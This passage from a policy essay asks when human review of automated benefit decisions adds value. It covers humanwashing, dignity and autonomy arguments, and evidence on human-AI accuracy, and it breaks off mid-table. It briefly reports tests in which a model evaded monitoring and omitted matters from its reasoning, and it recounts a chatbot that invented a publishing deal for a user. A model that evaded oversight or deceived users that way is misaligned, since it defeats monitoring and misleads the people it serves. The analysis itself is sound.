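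OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. Although the findings are about catching misbehaviour, not explaining decisions to users, they matter to a caseworker because they show that a model can leave important things out of its written reasoning, and readers are worst at noticing omissions.

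Models' reasoning could become harder to read. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design in which a model repeats some of its internal processing before it produces more text. They were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Users often see less of the reasoning than developers do. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries.

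A caseworker can still use a model's explanation as a list of claims to check. If the explanation mentions a second address, she can look for that address in the file. She shouldn't treat the explanation as proof of how the model reached its answer, or copy it into a letter to the claimant as the office's reason for its decision.

### What the claimant should be able to learn

A claimant whose payment has stopped needs different information than the caseworker does. Benefits applicants in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) described unclear decision letters, caseworkers who interpreted the same policy differently, and calculations they couldn't check. They also had trouble understanding what they could appeal because they didn't know how an office had reached its decision.

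*Beyond Explanation* (2026), which argues for a right to evidence, lists legal and political challenges to automated benefits systems and how much evidence the challengers could see. Challengers with full access succeeded in cases about Idaho's Medicaid programme and Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud. Those who challenged Indiana's automated welfare system had no access and failed. But challengers in California also had no access, and officials there reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits. People with strong cases may also find it easier to get evidence, so the list can't show how much difference access makes.

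A useful record of the claimant's case would have to show what the program and the caseworker each did, and in what order. The table compares what the record might contain under two of the office's arrangements.

| Entry | Caseworker confirms | Caseworker judges first |
|---|---|---|
| Program's output | High score; recommends holding the payment | The same |
| Grounds she could see | None | Three changes of address in a year |
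| Documents she opened | None | The claim and the letter from the shelter |
| Her view before the score | None | Pay; the letter explains the moves |
| Final decision | Hold, nine seconds after the recommendation appeared | Pay, unchanged after seeing the score |
| Working conditions | 200 claims that day; no file on the screen | 45 claims that day; no approval needed to depart from the recommendation |
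| Follow-up | None | Fault reported to the correction team |

Without such a record, either decision could reach the claimant in a letter with a caseworker's name at the bottom, leaving her unable to tell whether anyone considered her circumstances before stopping her payment. The record should also identify the version of the program and the score at which it recommended a hold, so that a later reviewer can reproduce the result. The claimant needs a plain summary, a way to see the rest of the record and the name of someone who can change the decision.

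The software should log times and opened documents automatically, because a caseworker who has to fill in every entry from memory may write down what she should have done instead of what she did. Only she can record her reasons, and she should do so before anyone questions them. An office might want a language model to write the letters, and some of the applicants hoped such models would explain how policies applied to them. A model could put the record into clear language, but without a record it may produce a plausible reason that nobody had.

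Such a detailed log could become another moral crumple zone. A logged time of nine seconds looks like the caseworker's negligence unless the log also shows the quota and the empty screen. Managers could also use the log to time her work and raise the quota.

Another concern is that fraudsters could learn to avoid whatever raises the score. This is a reason not to publish the whole formula, but the claimant should still be able to learn that her changes of address counted against her. If the office must withhold a reason for its decision, an independent reviewer should be able to see it.

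### Reassurance without information

The public can't tell from records of individual cases whether human review works, so people often have to rely on an organisation's general description of it. *Humanwashing* argues that "human in the loop" is a poor description. "Humanwashing" uses a person's presence to make a decision system sound safer than it is, just as "greenwashing" makes a product sound better for the environment than it is.

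The argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of loop. In a control loop, which is what engineers meant when they coined the phrase "in the loop", sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machinery. In an information loop, a person receives news but isn't normally expected to act on it, as when a friend keeps them "in the loop" about a house move. An organisation can say a human is "in the loop" when that person only receives information, and let the public assume the person is in control.

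According to *Humanwashing*, deployed decision systems usually aren't control loops, because information comes in from many sources and a decision goes out, but the result doesn't routinely go back to those sources. The paper accepts that some machine learning is a real loop, because people's feedback repeatedly changes the model. But people give that feedback to train the model, not to oversee decisions about anyone. The paper therefore suggests asking whether a claimed human role belongs to training or decision-making, what effect the person has, and what evidence shows it. If the person has no evident effect on decisions, the claim is probably humanwashing.

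*Humanwashing* is a position paper, not a survey of deployed systems, so it can't establish how many lack a return path. Its distinction still fits the benefits office. Nothing goes back to the program when the caseworker confirms a hold, but there is a return path when she judges first and the correction team acts on her report, because her decision then changes later scores.

Executives use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely. In Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025), a vice-president at Intuit Mailchimp claims that human involvement makes AI systems' decisions fit people's values and aims. Docusign's chief executive wants checkpoints for human judgement that don't sacrifice efficiency, and an executive at Goldman Sachs says the bank uses human "checkers" for sensitive work. The article gives no figures for how often these people find a mistake or how much time they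 have to check. Readers wouldn't expect error rates in short comments to a journalist, but they can't tell from these statements whether the human role has any effect.

The most informative example in the article is Operator, an OpenAI agent that could make restaurant reservations and buy concert tickets. It handed control to the user to enter passwords or payment details. Users therefore know exactly when they take part, although typing a card number doesn't mean they have considered whether the purchase is wise.

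### People sold as machines

Companies can also mislead the public by hiding people who do affect the outcome. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. He had raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' online purchases. Prosecutors alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that workers, including hundreds in a Philippine call centre, completed the purchases by hand.

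Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops used cameras and sensors to let customers leave without stopping at a till. *The Information* reported in 2024 that about 1,000 people in India helped to check purchases and label video, and that 700 of every 1,000 sales had needed human review in 2022. Amazon disputed this, saying its staff reviewed only a small minority of visits. Even by Amazon's account, people helped run a service that looked automatic to shoppers.

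Hidden work matters for the labour reasons Sarkar gives, but it also affects the people whose cases the workers handle. Suppose the benefits office buys an "automatic" document reader, and a contractor's staff secretly type up the letters it can't read. The claimant's letter gives the address of her shelter, and she doesn't know strangers are reading it. If one of them misreads a date, she may blame the software, and the office may spend weeks looking for a fault in it. The seller's accuracy figures would also partly measure the typists' work, so they might not hold if the seller later replaced the typists with software.

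### Describing and measuring the human role

*Humanwashing* recommends using the phrase much more sparingly. Another option is to keep it and require anyone who uses it to say what the person does. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) takes this approach. It keeps the idea of a shared loop but specifies how people and machines carry out each part: sensing, deciding and acting. Its starting example is a technician who regulates the temperature of an industrial oven. In the benefits office, the program detects a pattern in the claim, and the caseworker reads the file and decides. A complete description would also include who stops or releases the payment.

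A role can be precisely described and still be useless, so the office also has to measure its effect. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) show how to do this before an organisation relies on a tool. They gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance. These caseworkers advise applicants but don't decide claims. Some worked alone, while others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy the researchers set at levels from 53 to 100 per cent.

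Caseworkers alone got 49 per cent of the questions right. With chatbots that were at least 96 per cent accurate, they got 76 per cent. On the easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two thirds. A seller could truthfully advertise a chatbot as 96 per cent accurate, with a trained caseworker reviewing every answer. Buyers would reasonably expect the two together to be right at least 96 per cent of the time, but in this test they were wrong about a quarter of the time. Real clients also ask easier questions, so the test doesn't predict the error rate in practice, but buyers could not have learned of the problem from the chatbot's accuracy or the fact that a caseworker reviewed its answers.

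The benefits office could publish a short notice based on the same kind of test:

> A caseworker approves every hold before it takes effect. She has two and a quarter minutes for each claim and does not see the file. Last quarter we gave our caseworkers 50 closed cases in which the program had wrongly recommended a hold, and they caught 10 of the errors.

The numbers are invented, but an office that plants closed cases would have real ones. An outside auditor should choose the cases, because managers could otherwise pick errors that are easy to spot. The office should publish results for different groups of claimants and repeat the test whenever it changes the program or the quota.

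This office could also truthfully say that "a human in the loop reviews every decision." A claimant who read that might not appeal because she assumed that someone had considered her circumstances. If she read that caseworkers had missed 40 of 50 errors, she would know that an appeal was worth making.

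## Arguments from dignity, autonomy and moral skill

Suppose the benefits office buys a program that reads whole files, and a careful test shows that it makes fewer mistakes alone than with a caseworker's help. If better results were the only reason to involve the caseworker, the office could do without her. Arguments from dignity, autonomy and moral skill are meant to show that people should still take part. In its strongest form, the ethical principle applies however accurate a system becomes, so it is justified only if at least one of these arguments succeeds.

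### What the claimant is owed

The argument from dignity concerns how one person should treat another:

1. Stopping someone's income can do her serious harm.
2. Respect for her requires that whoever decides to do this be able to grasp what it means to her.
3. A machine can't grasp this.
4. A person should therefore make the decision.

Solove and Matsumi (2024), who write on law and technology, support the third premise. They think decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle and may never be. They also think automated decisions often rely too much on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision. The fraud-risk score, for example, counts the claimant's three moves but not her fear that her violent partner will find her.

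*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note by two Vatican departments, draws on the Christian tradition that regards human intelligence as a gift from God and as part of how he made humans "in the image of God". Tornielli (2025) explains in the Vatican's newspaper that AI performs tasks but does not think. However, the Vatican also wants people to evaluate each use of AI in context, by asking whether it promotes human dignity, the person's vocation and the common good. The office might argue that a program that pays honest claimants sooner would meet these criteria.

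People who don't share the religious premise can start from Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody should treat a person merely as a means. Germany's Constitutional Court relied on a similar idea of dignity in 2006, when it struck down a law that let the state shoot down a hijacked plane in some circumstances. The court held that this would treat people as objects and deprive them of their rights.

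The second premise is the most doubtful. Few people feel insulted when a machine marks their multiple-choice exam, even if the result will decide their career. What the mark means to a candidate has no bearing on what the mark should be. The premise is more plausible when a decision's effect on someone is relevant to the decision. Three weeks without money might force the claimant back to her violent partner, so the office should require stronger evidence before holding her payment than it would for someone with savings.

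Engineers could write that into the program by requiring stronger evidence against anyone living in a shelter. The program would then respond correctly to her situation without understanding it. A supporter of the dignity argument has to say that the understanding still matters. It clearly does in a letter of condolence, which loses its point if nobody meant it. A benefit payment is different, because the claimant can buy the same food with it whoever approved it. But when the office holds a payment on suspicion of fraud, it also signals that it doubts her honesty, and she can reasonably want a person to have considered her first. The argument is therefore stronger for holds than for payments.

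### The indifferent official

A caseworker who never looks up from her screen shows the claimant no respect either. She can understand what three weeks without money would mean, but with 200 claims to finish she may not try. If the claimant is owed only a decision-maker with this ability, an indifferent official is enough, and the argument gives the claimant very little. But if the official must also use the ability, many human decisions fall short too.

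Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, suggests in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that a machine's impersonal treatment may sometimes be more dignified than a human's. He points out that appearing before an official can mean having a powerful stranger examine your faults and perhaps take a dislike to you. He mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot that people found easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged, and thinks an automated system might similarly spare welfare recipients some stigma. He offers these examples as suggestive, not conclusive.

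The claimant might well rather type an account of the violence into a form than describe it to someone across a counter, but that doesn't mean the claimant wants a machine to decide what happens next. Woebot's users weren't asking it to decide whether they got money for rent.

The official's ability to understand has some value even when she doesn't use it, because the claimant can tell her that she should have read the letter from the shelter, and the official may feel ashamed and read it. The claimant can't shame a program, although she can reproach the managers who bought it. The dignity argument thus gives the claimant grounds to complain about an indifferent official as well as about the machine. It supports employing a caseworker who has time to consider the claim, but not one who only confirms the program's recommendation.

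### Judges who can be judged

Another version of the dignity argument doesn't depend on what a machine can understand. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that judge and judged must be able to change places:

1. In a democracy, people who judge others should be vulnerable to the same kind of judgement themselves.
2. A machine can't be vulnerable in this way.
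3. Machines should therefore not judge people, even if they do it more accurately.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson call this condition role-reversibility, and they say the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their main example is the criminal jury. Jurors know that they could one day be in the dock, which gives their judgement a sense of "there but for the grace of god" and makes it a form of self-rule. They don't claim that juries came into existence for this reason, but they think it is among the best reasons for keeping them.

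In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) connect role-reversibility with mercy. They argue that being able to change places makes people more merciful, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. Huq thinks mercy is a poor foundation for a right to a human decision, because an official may grant mercy but nobody can demand it. Both views could be correct, since a legal system may need room for mercy even though no particular defendant is entitled to it. The claimant, though, needs the office to recognise that she is telling the truth, not to show her mercy.

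The first premise doesn't specify how likely the exchange of places has to be. Almost anyone could lose everything and claim benefits, but a manager with a large pension probably never will, and the remote possibility may not make him any more sympathetic to claimants. If the chance has to be realistic, many human judges fail the test, because a judge from a wealthy family may have little prospect of ever being in the same position as most of her defendants.

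Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in other ways. Role-reversibility could be necessary for human judges but not for machines. For example, one end might be to restrain people from imposing burdens that they will never bear, and a program doesn't need that restraint because it has no comfort of its own to protect.

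This reply is convincing about the program but not about the managers who set the threshold for a hold, because they could impose a burden they will never bear. If role-reversibility is valuable, the office has a reason to include people who have lived on benefits when it sets that threshold, whether or not a caseworker reviews each claim.

### Whose autonomy

The argument from autonomy has a similar uncertainty about which people it protects:

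1. People should be the authors of the choices that govern their lives.
2. An automated system can weaken this authorship while leaving people with the appearance of choice.
3. People should therefore take an active part in decisions made with such systems.

Supporters of a human in the loop usually mean that the professional should take part. But the choices that govern a claimant's life are hers, and a caseworker who carefully makes them all for her hasn't given her any autonomy. Ji asks instead whether the people affected by decisions still have room to understand, question and reshape them.

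Ji starts from a distinction by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A person *opts* when she faces a transforming and often irreversible choice as her own, aware of the life she is giving up. She *converts* when a new outlook is forced on her, and *drifts* when she enters a new life by small steps without noticing the commitment. The distinction concerns how a person enters a future, regardless of how well it turns out, so someone can drift into a happy life. Ji describes an "illusion of opting", in which people appear to make a meaningful choice while an AI system pushes them towards conversion or drift.

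One of Ji's examples is a man in Guangdong, China, who worked twelve-hour shifts as a security guard and wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot praised his work for months, then claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract worth 100,000 yuan with 30 per cent royalties. It told him where in his town to meet an agent and sign, but nobody came. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to demand an explanation.

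Part of the guard's problem was that the chatbot made things up, but it was also one of his few listeners. He needed another person involved on his side of the conversation, such as a friend who knew about publishing and could have warned him. A company employee who approved the chatbot's messages might have had no idea what they meant to him.

In a less dramatic case, a program in the benefits office might recommend that the claimant train as a warehouse worker, because people with similar records found jobs fastest that way. She had hoped to finish a nursing course that she broke off when she left her partner. The screen lets her choose, but it lists the nursing course last and marks it "low chance of success". Refusing the recommendation might look uncooperative, so she drifts into accepting it, and the office records this as her choice.

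Ji proposes three requirements for systems that influence such choices:

- **Existential honesty:** the system should make clear what it can't know and what it assumes. In this case it would have to say that "success" means finding any job quickly.
- **Ecological rationality:** its guidance should fit people's actual circumstances. A claimant in a shelter has fewer people to ask for advice and less room for mistakes than someone with savings.
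- **Counterfactual reparation:** institutions should preserve and repair the alternatives that people lose. The office could keep the nursing place open, or help her return to it if the warehouse course goes badly.

A caseworker could help with all three by asking what the claimant wants and telling her that she may refuse. But a caseworker whose manager counts how many people find jobs could also push claimants into warehouse work. Ji acknowledges that teachers, families and markets have always shaped what people hope for, but argues that AI can compress a slow process of trying and reconsidering into one ready-made path. That is plausible, but Ji supports it with philosophical argument and a few cases, which can't establish how often it happens.

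The concept also fits a withheld payment less neatly than a training course, because the claimant doesn't choose the hold. Her decision to leave her violent partner is a strong example of opting, and the hold may undo that decision by leaving her unable to live on her own. To protect her autonomy, the office has to let her speak before it acts and help her recover if it gets the decision wrong. It needs a caseworker only insofar as the caseworker makes these things possible.

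### Practice at hard decisions

The argument from moral skill is about the people who decide. Green, in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, defines moral deskilling as losing the skill of making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. He credits the idea to the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Vallor (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, uses examples from automated weapons, new media and social robots, and argues that people need moral skills to develop practical wisdom and a virtuous character. Applied to human participation, the argument runs roughly as follows:

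1. People acquire practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for and do it, by making hard decisions and living with the results.
2. If machines make those decisions, people get less practice.
3. People will then lose practical wisdom or never acquire it.
4. Society needs people who have it, partly so that they can decide what machines should do.
5. People should therefore go on making hard decisions, even some that machines would make equally well.

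Given the fourth premise, the loss of moral skill would matter even if the machines worked perfectly. Someone would still have to decide whether a benefits office should value speed over caution, and people who have never had to refuse anyone money may decide badly.

The first premise needs qualifying, because practice can also teach bad habits. A caseworker who makes 200 hurried decisions a day and gets little feedback may learn to stop thinking about the people involved. The evidence from colonoscopy is also a poor guide to whether moral skill fades. A similar test of moral skill would need cases with agreed right answers, which the hardest moral decisions often lack.

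The second premise isn't always true either. Vallor thinks technology could also improve people's moral skills, which she calls upskilling. If the program paid the straightforward claims, the caseworker could spend her day on the difficult ones and would get more practice at hard decisions. But the office could also use the program to cut staff. Vallor warns that market and cultural forces don't currently favour the better outcomes. *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017) adds that machine expertise, or something that only resembles it, will often look like a convenient substitute for human wisdom. In the past, automation eventually created new and richer kinds of work, but the chapter argues that present conditions may disrupt this pattern.

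Another problem is that the caseworker would be practising on the claimant. If the caseworker wrongly stops her money when the program would have paid her correctly, the caseworker may learn from the mistake, but that does little to help her. Kant's principle applies here too, since the office would come close to using her as a means to someone else's education. Hospitals handle the same problem by supervising student doctors. The office could have new caseworkers practise on closed files, and have a colleague check their early decisions before anyone loses money. Practising on closed files can't teach caseworkers to live with the consequences of a decision, but it doesn't harm claimants.

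The argument therefore supports keeping people in work that involves hard decisions. It gives the office no reason to have a person approve a routine payment, because she learns nothing from doing so.

### A right to a better machine

Huq accepts that machines sometimes treat people badly but thinks a human decision is usually the wrong remedy. He discusses a case described by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was refused federal housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into the result. Most people who hear this conclude that everyone should have access to such a person.

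Huq objects that one case can't settle which system is best:

1. A right to human review affects everyone who uses it, including people whom the machine classified correctly.
2. Reviewers will correct some mistakes, but they will also make new ones.
3. The people who ask for review won't be only, or even mainly, those whom the machine has wronged. Wealth, education and confidence also affect who appeals.
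4. Review uses time and money that the government could spend on finding and fixing the machine's faults.
5. A right to human review may therefore leave more people with wrong decisions than a right to a better machine would.

Huq calls the undeserving applicants "Elizabeth Taylors" and doubts that an official could easily tell them from the Catherines. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he gives the example of wealthy parents who challenge their children's low but correct grades. If human reviewers wrongly raise some of these grades, the total number of errors goes up.

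Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, the machine must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common standards of performance. Its design must also respect due process, privacy and equality, though Huq leaves the details for later work. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* agrees with him and expects that the public, which now prefers human decisions, may in time call for decisions made by AI.

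Huq also doubts that dignity alone can support a right to a human decision, because the word has so many meanings. One survey found that US Supreme Court justices had used it in five different senses. If the claimant wants an explanation, he argues, another program may provide a better one than an official could. If she simply wants to deal with a person, he thinks that may be little more than an aesthetic preference, which her children might not share. But wanting someone to hear you before they treat you as a suspected fraudster is a view about how people should treat each other, unlike a preference about the colour of the office walls. Huq may be right that such views change, but that doesn't make the present ones mistaken.

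Huq's argument is also weaker for fraud than for many other decisions, as one of his own examples helps show. The example, adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith, involves a laptop that shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. If the screen had been another colour, the friend would probably have noticed, but the owner would still have believed it was blue. Huq concedes that this difference can matter when the state assigns responsibility for something that has already happened, but he thinks it matters much less for predictions, which are what governments mostly use machine learning for.

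The office uses the fraud-risk score to decide whether to suspect a particular woman of lying, though the score looks like a prediction. Her score would be just as high if she were honest, so it resembles the owner's belief. Reading her letter is more like looking at the screen. This difference is a good reason to require evidence about her before stopping her money, but it isn't yet a reason to require a human reader. Huq notes that a machine can also use evidence about individuals, and the office's new program would read the letter.

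Huq's own limits on automation leave more room for people, because he thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical component, now and for the foreseeable future. He says machines could plausibly make welfare decisions, and many of these do apply fixed rules to known facts. If the law sets an income limit, an official can't waive it for a claimant with a moving story. But deciding how sure the office must be before it leaves someone without money is an ethical decision. Managers may make it once, when they set the threshold of certainty, or a caseworker may make it again for each person.

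### How much accuracy to give up

A claimant who insists on a human judge may have to accept a greater risk of a wrong decision. In the invented example below, an office receives 1,000 honest claims and 50 fraudulent ones. It could let the program decide alone, or give caseworkers enough time to decide every claim without it. It could also follow New Zealand's plan, in which the program pays the claims it doesn't flag and sends the rest to a caseworker. The program flags 10 honest claims and 40 fraudulent ones, and the caseworker clears 6 of the honest ones and 10 of the fraudulent ones.

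| Who decides | Honest claims wrongly held | Fraudulent claims paid | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Caseworker alone | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Program pays, caseworker decides flagged claims | 4 | 20 | 24 |

If the woman in the shelter chooses a caseworker over the program, her risk of a wrongful hold rises from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent. A hold lasts three weeks, so the extra risk costs her about two and a half hours' money on average (21 days × 0.005). She might gladly accept that to have someone who will read her letter and believe it. If caseworkers wrongly held 6 per cent of honest claims, the average cost would be just over a day's money, and she might hesitate.

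The average loss of two and a half hours' money is a poor guide for her, however, because nobody loses that amount. Five more people in every 1,000 lose three weeks' money, and if she is one of them she may have to go back to her partner. Someone with savings can afford to take that risk to get a human hearing. The claimant needs a person who understands her situation more than someone with savings does, but she also has more to lose from that person's mistakes.

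The office could respect each claimant's autonomy by letting her choose between the program and the caseworker. She would need to know both error rates, and fraudsters would presumably choose whichever was easier to fool. A collective choice, by contrast, can harm people who did not want it. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes. The city found far fewer once people made the decisions instead. Residents may have had good reasons to distrust the program, but the change left some households with defective pipes, whether or not they had supported it.

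The third arrangement avoids much of this conflict. The caseworker reviews every flagged claim before anyone stops a payment, so fewer honest claimants suffer a wrongful hold than under the program alone, and their protection doesn't depend on having the confidence to appeal. Total errors still rise from 20 to 24 because she also clears ten fraudulent claims. Huq would point out that the money paid on those claims could have gone to people in need.

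Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of error is. The caseworker prevents six wrongful holds but lets through ten fraudulent payments, so the office should involve her if it thinks a wrongful hold is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a fraudulent payment. Criminal courts make a much stronger judgement of this kind when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt. If a wrongful hold might force a woman to return to a violent home, it seems easily more than 1.7 times as bad as a fraudulent payment.

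A still better program would make the choice harder. Suppose it wrongly flagged only one honest claimant, and the caseworker cleared her but also cleared ten fraudulent claims. The office would then pay ten fraudsters to protect one person, and none of the other flagged claimants' hearings would correct a wrongful hold. The argument for keeping the caseworker would rest mostly on dignity. Dignity could still justify a hearing before the office treats someone as a suspected fraudster, at least while the burden on other claimants is modest. It is much harder to see why an honest claimant should wait for a person to approve a payment that the program could make today.

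## When the machine is more accurate than the person

A caseworker who approves a program's decisions may add mistakes as well as delay. This leads to a serious objection to the ethical principle:

1. People have a claim to have decisions about them made by the procedure with the fewest serious errors.
2. For some tasks, a machine makes fewer serious errors alone than a machine and a person make together.
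3. For those tasks, the person should therefore step back.

Most human-AI systems are built in the hope of complementarity, in which a person and a machine together do better than either does alone. Experiments show that this is less common than people expect. The second premise may still seem odd, because a person who can see the machine's answer can always accept it, and any mistake she corrects looks like a gain.

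### A hundred experiments

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. To compare tasks as different as classifying birds and spotting fake reviews, they used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

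On average, people working with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The table shows how the second comparison varied.

| Results included | Together, against the better of the two alone (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
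| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In a decision task, people choose from fixed options, as the caseworker does when she pays or holds a claim. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, since only 34 of the 370 results came from them, but it differed significantly from the loss in decision tasks.

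Whether a person working with an AI is more accurate than the AI alone can depend on which of them is better at the task. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, an AI system was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. On the reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI's help, which was still below the AI's own score. On the birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

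The loss in these results is relative to the AI alone, so they don't support the inference in *Humanwashing* that improving a model may lead to worse outcomes. People gained more from AI when it was better than they were (*g* = 0.74, compared with people alone), but they still performed worse than the AI alone. A better model can therefore improve people's decisions while making it harder to justify involving them.

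The results varied widely between experiments, and researchers may not have studied the arrangements that organisations use. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examines all 74 papers behind the analysis and finds that most of the research gave people little chance to learn. Studies that told participants whether their answers were right had somewhat better results. The AI's explanations were associated with complementarity when people got this feedback and with losses when they didn't. These are only associations, but they suggest that people can learn when to rely on a machine. The experiments with worse results may therefore be a good guide to the benefits office, where a caseworker seldom finds out that she was wrong.

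### The same result with newer systems

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. As of 26 October 2026, people with generative AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

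Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Such experiments can show that a tool helps its users, but not whether the tool would have done better alone.

The agents may have missed studies or misread them, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. When they left out eight experiments with unusual results, the loss shrank to −0.20. The exact figure is therefore less reliable than the overall pattern, which matches the 2024 analysis even though the two analyses share almost no studies.

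*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with it scored 76 per cent and those without it 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Sánchez also describes a trial in which doctors trained in how AI works still followed a model's wrong advice.

This supports the second premise for written cases. But someone had already decided which facts about each patient to write down, whereas a doctor in a clinic has to work out what to ask and examine. The 92 per cent therefore doesn't show how well GPT-4 would do in the doctor's place. GPT-4 is now an old model, so newer ones may have a larger lead on cases like these.

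### Reading mammograms

Breast screening offers better evidence, because researchers have tested AI there on very large numbers of real patients. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (double reading). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the MASAI trial, which compared double reading with a system in which AI decided whether one radiologist or two should read a mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either method and excluded 19 from the analysis. The table combines the paper's percentages with counts from Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*.

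| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, and specificity is the share of healthy women it cleared. The rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported reading was not much worse on this measure and may have been better.

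Radiologists also had 44 per cent less reading to do, according to Sánchez. However, the trial doesn't test the objection directly, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so no group was screened by AI alone. It shows that a second radiologist can skip many cases without making screening worse.

The ScreenTrustCAD study comes closer to a direct test. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists (0.98 times as many), while one radiologist with AI found slightly more (1.04 times as many). Adding a radiologist to the AI may therefore have improved detection slightly. Detection rates alone don't show how accurate a system is, however, because one that called every woman back for more tests would find every cancer.

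A Spanish trial went further and let AI clear some mammograms by itself. It compared this method with double reading in about 31,000 women (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Radiologists read only about a third of the mammograms (Allegretto, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*). The AI method found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under double reading, according to the trial's abstract on cancer.fr. But the rate at which women were called back was about 15 per cent higher, and the researchers couldn't show that this stayed within the limit they had set. With ordinary digital mammography, the AI method found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and, if the abstract's 1.3 per cent means percentage points, led to 13 more women being called back, or about eight extra recalls for each extra cancer.

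This resembles New Zealand's plan to let a program approve simple injury claims, but a wrong approval there would only cost the insurer money. If the Spanish system wrongly clears a mammogram, a woman with cancer goes home untreated, so the case for letting it decide alone depends much more on its accuracy.

*AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes an even larger trial, now under way, with 700,000 women at 30 sites. It will examine whether software can replace the second reader.

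These results look better than those of the laboratory experiments partly because the comparison is different. The Swedish and Spanish trials compared AI-supported screening with radiologists alone, and in the laboratory, too, people with AI usually beat people alone. The trials also changed who read which mammograms, whereas in over 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

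### When review helps

An office can calculate whether a caseworker's review reduces errors. Let *e* be the program's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that she corrects and *w* the share of its right outputs that she wrongly overturns. The final error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

The first part is the errors she misses, and the second is the errors she creates. Review helps only if she corrects more outputs than she spoils, that is, if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. The simpler formula for undetected errors, *e*(1 − *d*), left out the second part, which amounts to assuming that a supervisor never overturns a right answer.

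Suppose the caseworker corrects half of the program's errors (*c* = 50%) and overturns 3 per cent of its right outputs (*w* = 3%). In a day of 200 claims, the results are:

| Program's error rate | Errors without her | She corrects | She spoils | Errors with her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
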